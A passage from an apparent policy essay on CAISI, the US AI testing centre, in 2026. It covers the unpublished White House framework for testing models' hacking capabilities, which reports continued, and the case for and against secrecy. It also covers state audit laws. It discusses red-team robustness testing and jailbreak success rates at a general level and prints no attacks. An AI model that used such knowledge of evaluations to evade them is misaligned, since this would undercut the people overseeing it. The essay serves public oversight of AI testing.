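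The order set a deadline for a framework to govern the tests, and a White House official said in early August that the administration had met it. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) explains that the tests gauge whether a model can carry out cyberattacks. The White House didn't release the framework and wouldn't disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). It also withheld the testing metrics (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). On 10 September, CBS News reported that the framework was still unpublished.

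As described, the framework is about dangerous capability, so even full publication might tell the owner of a mailbox agent nothing about its robustness.

Also in August, members of Congress began asking why CAISI had stopped publishing its reports on how safely certain AI systems performed. Fall resigned after a few months in the job. By November the head of CAISI's parent institute was also the centre's acting director.

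*Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (Associated Press, 2026), published on 8 November, first reported the informal reporting line to the White House, based on the accounts of two former officials who spoke anonymously. The White House didn't answer specific questions about the centre. Critics told the Associated Press that the executive branch might alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

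An office that reports to the White House may get a bigger budget and better access to companies, but it may also find it harder to publish a result that embarrasses a favoured company or helps one that is out of favour. The dismissal of Burns gives grounds for the second concern, if the reported reason is correct. The centre has little legal protection against political pressure. In May it still lacked a permanent basis in law, and draft bills to give it one hadn't passed.

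CAISI also has a small budget of $10 million a year. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. The budget limits how many models CAISI can attack and how many skilled attackers it can employ, but it doesn't explain why test results go unpublished, since posting a finished report costs almost nothing.

### Which publications stopped

The table lists some of what CAISI and the rest of NIST published in 2026. These publications complicate the Associated Press's report that CAISI had stopped publishing its research.

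| Date | Reports on particular models | Guidance and methods |
|---|---|---|
| January | | Draft AI 800-2, on benchmark tests |
| February | | AI 800-3, on statistics |
| May | DeepSeek V4 Pro | |
| July | GLM-5.2 | |
| October | | Incident practices, with the NSA and CISA |
| November | | Draft on measuring uplift |

According to CAISI (2026), staff finished the GLM-5.2 assessment on 8 July and released it on 17 July. Any complete halt to model reports must therefore have begun after 17 July, at most a few weeks before Congress started asking questions. Any halt that began earlier did not cover every model. CAISI and UK AISI also jointly assessed another Chinese model, Kimi K3, during the year.

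Work on guidance continued, with the draft on uplift opening for comment in the same month as the Associated Press story. DualChem, which Scale AI built with CAISI, came out in October, but it was Scale that released the results.

Draft guidance on how to count attempts helps laboratories that run tests, but the bus company and the owner of a mailbox agent want to know how particular products performed. Some of the guidance most relevant to robustness was also still unpublished in March, when a NIST briefing listed guidelines on agent security as upcoming. An earlier public request for information on the subject had drawn about 400 submissions, whose topics included how to measure an agent's security and how to limit what it can access.

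### Is the secrecy justified?

Publishing a working attack helps criminals, which justifies keeping the exact wording of attacks private until the developer has fixed the weakness, or for longer if the same wording works on other models. It doesn't justify withholding the success rate. In the GLM-5.2 report, CAISI gave the number of attacks, where it hid them, how it chose them and how often they succeeded, without printing any of them. A published ranking does show criminals which model is weakest, but they can learn that by trying a few public jailbreaks, whereas buyers have no such easy method.

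National security is another reason given for secrecy. The choice of tests could reveal what American agencies know about foreign hackers, and attackers could copy the methods in a detailed account of how a model breaks into a system. Homeland Security News Wire accepts that some details should stay classified but argues for narrow restrictions. It sees no reason to hide which models the framework covers or what criteria the evaluators use. That seems right, as long as the evaluators keep the test items secret.

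Companies can refuse to take part in testing, and they might if CAISI published every result. This is the strongest argument against full publication, because CAISI would have nothing to publish without access to the models. Unreleased models are also commercial secrets, but much of that secrecy loses its purpose after release, when customers can use the model and rivals can probe it. Face recognition developers accept that NIST publishes their results by name, but nobody has tried this with frontier models, so it isn't clear that companies would withdraw.

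The drawback of keeping the results confidential is that buyers cannot use them to compare models. Five American companies have agreements with CAISI, but someone choosing between their models for an email agent has only the companies' own tests, whose results can conflict.

Secrecy also makes errors harder to correct. When CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on mathematics, it used a prompt that Z.ai had supplied and noted that scores were 5% to 10% lower without it. An evaluator who hadn't known about the prompt would have underrated the model, and Z.ai could have pointed this out if the report was public. In a robustness test, a formatting fault might similarly prevent an attack from reaching the model. The model would then look very robust, and a developer who saw the result in private would have little reason to complain.

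The effect on public trust is harder to determine. Homeland Security News Wire warns that people will suspect favouritism whether the government approves or blocks a model, and will have no way to find out if they are right. Publishing the testing framework wouldn't automatically make people trust the tests. If the framework relied on a short list of old attacks, readers should trust it less, but they would at least have a reason for their opinion.

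The arguments for secrecy therefore support withholding attack wording, classified methods and results on unreleased models, but not the whole framework or the results for a model that millions of people already use. CAISI could publish the threat model, the configuration it tested, the attacker's budget and the success rate for each task some weeks after release, once the developer has had time to fix the problems found.

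### Outside checks required by state law

Private evaluators could fill some of the gap. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have promoted independent firms that vet their safety practices, but the companies can limit these firms' access and dispense with their evaluations, according to the Associated Press. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology group, asked what role is left for government testing if companies set up their own evaluation systems or hire outsiders.

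A legal duty would make it harder for a company to skip an outside check, and the states have begun to move toward imposing one. Illinois's SB 315 provides for outside audits of AI developers from 2028. California's AB 1405 deals with a registry of AI auditors.

An audit duty requires somebody to check, and a registry helps determine who may do it, but neither provides a method for testing robustness. Without an agreed method, one auditor might sign off after reading the developer's own red-team report and confirming that the company had followed its written procedures, while another might spend three weeks trying to hijack the model.

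An auditor who wants repeat business from a client has a reason to prefer the first approach. A registry could help by making auditors disclose such ties and removing those who do poor work, but it too would need a method for judging their work.

NIST is well placed to supply a testing standard for auditors. Auditors could use its outline for a standard on testing and evaluation, its statistical guidance and its planned guidelines on agent security to work out how to state a threat model, set a budget and report uncertainty. These documents would be voluntary at the federal level, but a state could adopt them by reference. Illinois's timetable leaves a little over a year for that work.
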